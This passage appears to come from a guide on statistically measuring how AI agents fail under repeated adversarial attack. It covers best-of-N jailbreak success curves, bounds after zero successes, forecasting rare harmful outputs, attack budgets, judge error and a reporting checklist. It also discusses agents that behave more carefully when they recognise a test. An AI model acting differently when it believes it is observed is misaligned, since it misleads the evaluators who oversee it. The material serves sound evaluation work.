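| How vulnerable 100 tasks are | Tasks broken after 1 attempt each | Tasks broken after 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt at every task has a 1% chance | 1 | 63 |
| Ten tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1 | 10 |
| One task always breaks, the rest never do | 1 | 1 |

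Differences between tasks can also reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One did worse than the other on the first attempt but better by the 15th.

Their method estimates from a modest number of attempts how success rates vary between tasks, and uses this to predict the results of a longer attack:

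share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

A small α means that many tasks are almost impossible to break, so extra attempts help slowly. If 40% of tasks break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 76% should break within 1,000. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

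Attempts also stop being independent when one side learns from them, as the attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiment did. At a temperature of zero, a tester may learn little more from sending the same text 100 times than from sending it once.

### What zero successes means

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after zero successes in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

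This limit covers only that attack on tasks like those tested. Another attack might work every time. The limit is also much weaker if the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten tasks. Ten tasks are a small sample, so even if all ten are completely safe, up to 26% of similar tasks could be vulnerable.

A 1% limit on the failure rate may be far too high for a widely used agent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion by plain testing would take about three billion attempts without a failure.

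### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use tests in which nothing goes wrong. A request that a model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measured this chance for each request and tracked how the highest one grew as they tried more requests.

The growth followed a regular pattern. Suppose the most dangerous of ten requests succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous of 100 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most dangerous of 1,000 should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous of 10,000 about once in 60.

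Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous requests in samples of 100 to 1,000, then predicted the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The requests were for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure on a given input. *Importance sampling* draws replies from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. If the modified model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain bad reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026)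 instead samples from the original model and shifts effort toward unfinished replies that seem, from the model's internal activity, to be heading for a failure. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial agents usually lack.

None of these forecasts is an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. But an attacker who searches for the worst input can find one that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

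### Plotting loss against effort

A single figure for an agent's worst-case loss hides how hard the tester looked. It is more informative to plot the largest loss found at several attack budgets. Here is an invented example with two purchasing agents:

| Practice conversations for the seller | Loss found, agent A | Loss found, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 | $15 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $18 |
| 10,000 | $35 | $19 |

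Agent A looks safer than Agent B at 1,000 conversations and much worse at 10,000, so the better choice depends on how much effort real sellers are likely to make. A company that buys printers twice a year might prefer A, while one whose agent negotiates with the same large suppliers every day should probably prefer B.

To draw such a curve, the tester pauses the search at each budget, picks the best attack found so far and scores it in new conversations. Repeating the search from several random starting points shows how much the curve depends on chance. A flat curve may mean that the target is robust or that training has stalled. To help tell these apart, the tester can plant weaknesses in the target and check whether the search finds them.

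Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks on two targets. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, 5,000 hands cost $3.27 with GPT-5.4 Nano and $1,915 with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. An attacker with a fixed sum of money could practise nearly 600 times as much against the smaller model. Allowing the same number of hands against each model removes that difference, but then the budget no longer reflects what a real attack would cost, so it is best to report both hands and dollars.

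Even with the same number of games against each target, the attacker's settings may suit one target better. If a tester spent a month adjusting the training against agent A and then reused the settings on agent B, B might lose less because the settings weren't adjusted for it. The tester should put similar effort into adjusting the attack for each target and also run each finished attacker against the other target.

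### Whether the number still applies

An attack's score also depends on who decides whether it succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both comply with exactly half of harmful requests. An automated judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, so it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. In general,

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

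False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attacks on an agent that resists them all. The tester should check the judge's accuracy separately for each target, or use software to check what the agent did.

Small changes to the prompt can also change the result. Multiplying all the prizes by the same number leaves the equilibrium of matching pennies unchanged. But when Foster had Gemma 4 play Column without reasoning, against a Row player whose top prize was eight times the base, the model chose Left 21% of the time with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. An exploit that depends on how often the model chooses Left could work much better at one scale than at another. Testers should use the prompts and stakes the agent will face in deployment,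 and include some variations.

A new model version needs a new test. Rerunning the saved attacks takes little work and shows whether known weaknesses remain. If they all fail, the tester still has to search for new attacks, as the retrained attacks on KataGo showed. The report should give the exact version and the dates of testing, because a figure measured on an old version is a lower bound for the new one only if the attack still works.

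An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. If it is more careful in tests than with real customers, the tests will understate its losses. Foster's prompts told the models that they were taking part in a decision-making study, which is normal in an economics experiment but is not something a purchasing agent would see at work.

To check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a tester can run the same attacks in two settings, one built from real business records and the other with obvious signs of a test. If the agent loses more in the realistic setting, the tester should report the loss from that setting. If the losses are equal, the agent may have ignored the signs, or it may have recognised both settings as tests. If the tester can read the agent's reasoning, remarks about being tested suggest that it recognised the test, but an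 agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What a report must state

A reader needs the following information to judge a worst-case figure or compare it with another:

- the target's exact model version, prompt, tools, memory and sampling settings, what the software does with invalid replies, and the dates of testing
- what the opponent wants, what it knows, which moves it can make, whether it can collude, and whether the target's memory survives between attempts
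- the payoff, the baseline and, in a general-sum game, both players' results
- every kind of attack the tester tried, including those that failed, and how much work went into adapting each one to the target
- the attack budget in queries, money and expert hours, with the loss found at several budgets
- which data the tester used to train the opponents, to choose the strongest and to score it
- the loss with its margin of error, any correction for luck, and the rule for when to stop
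- for a success rate, the number of attempts, whether it counts single attempts or tasks broken at least once, how results vary between tasks, and how often the judge is wrong on this target
- whether the same attacks worked on a deliberately weakened copy of the target
- how closely the test matched actual use, and any signs that the agent recognised it as a test
- the result of every scored game, including invalid ones, so that someone else can recalculate the figure
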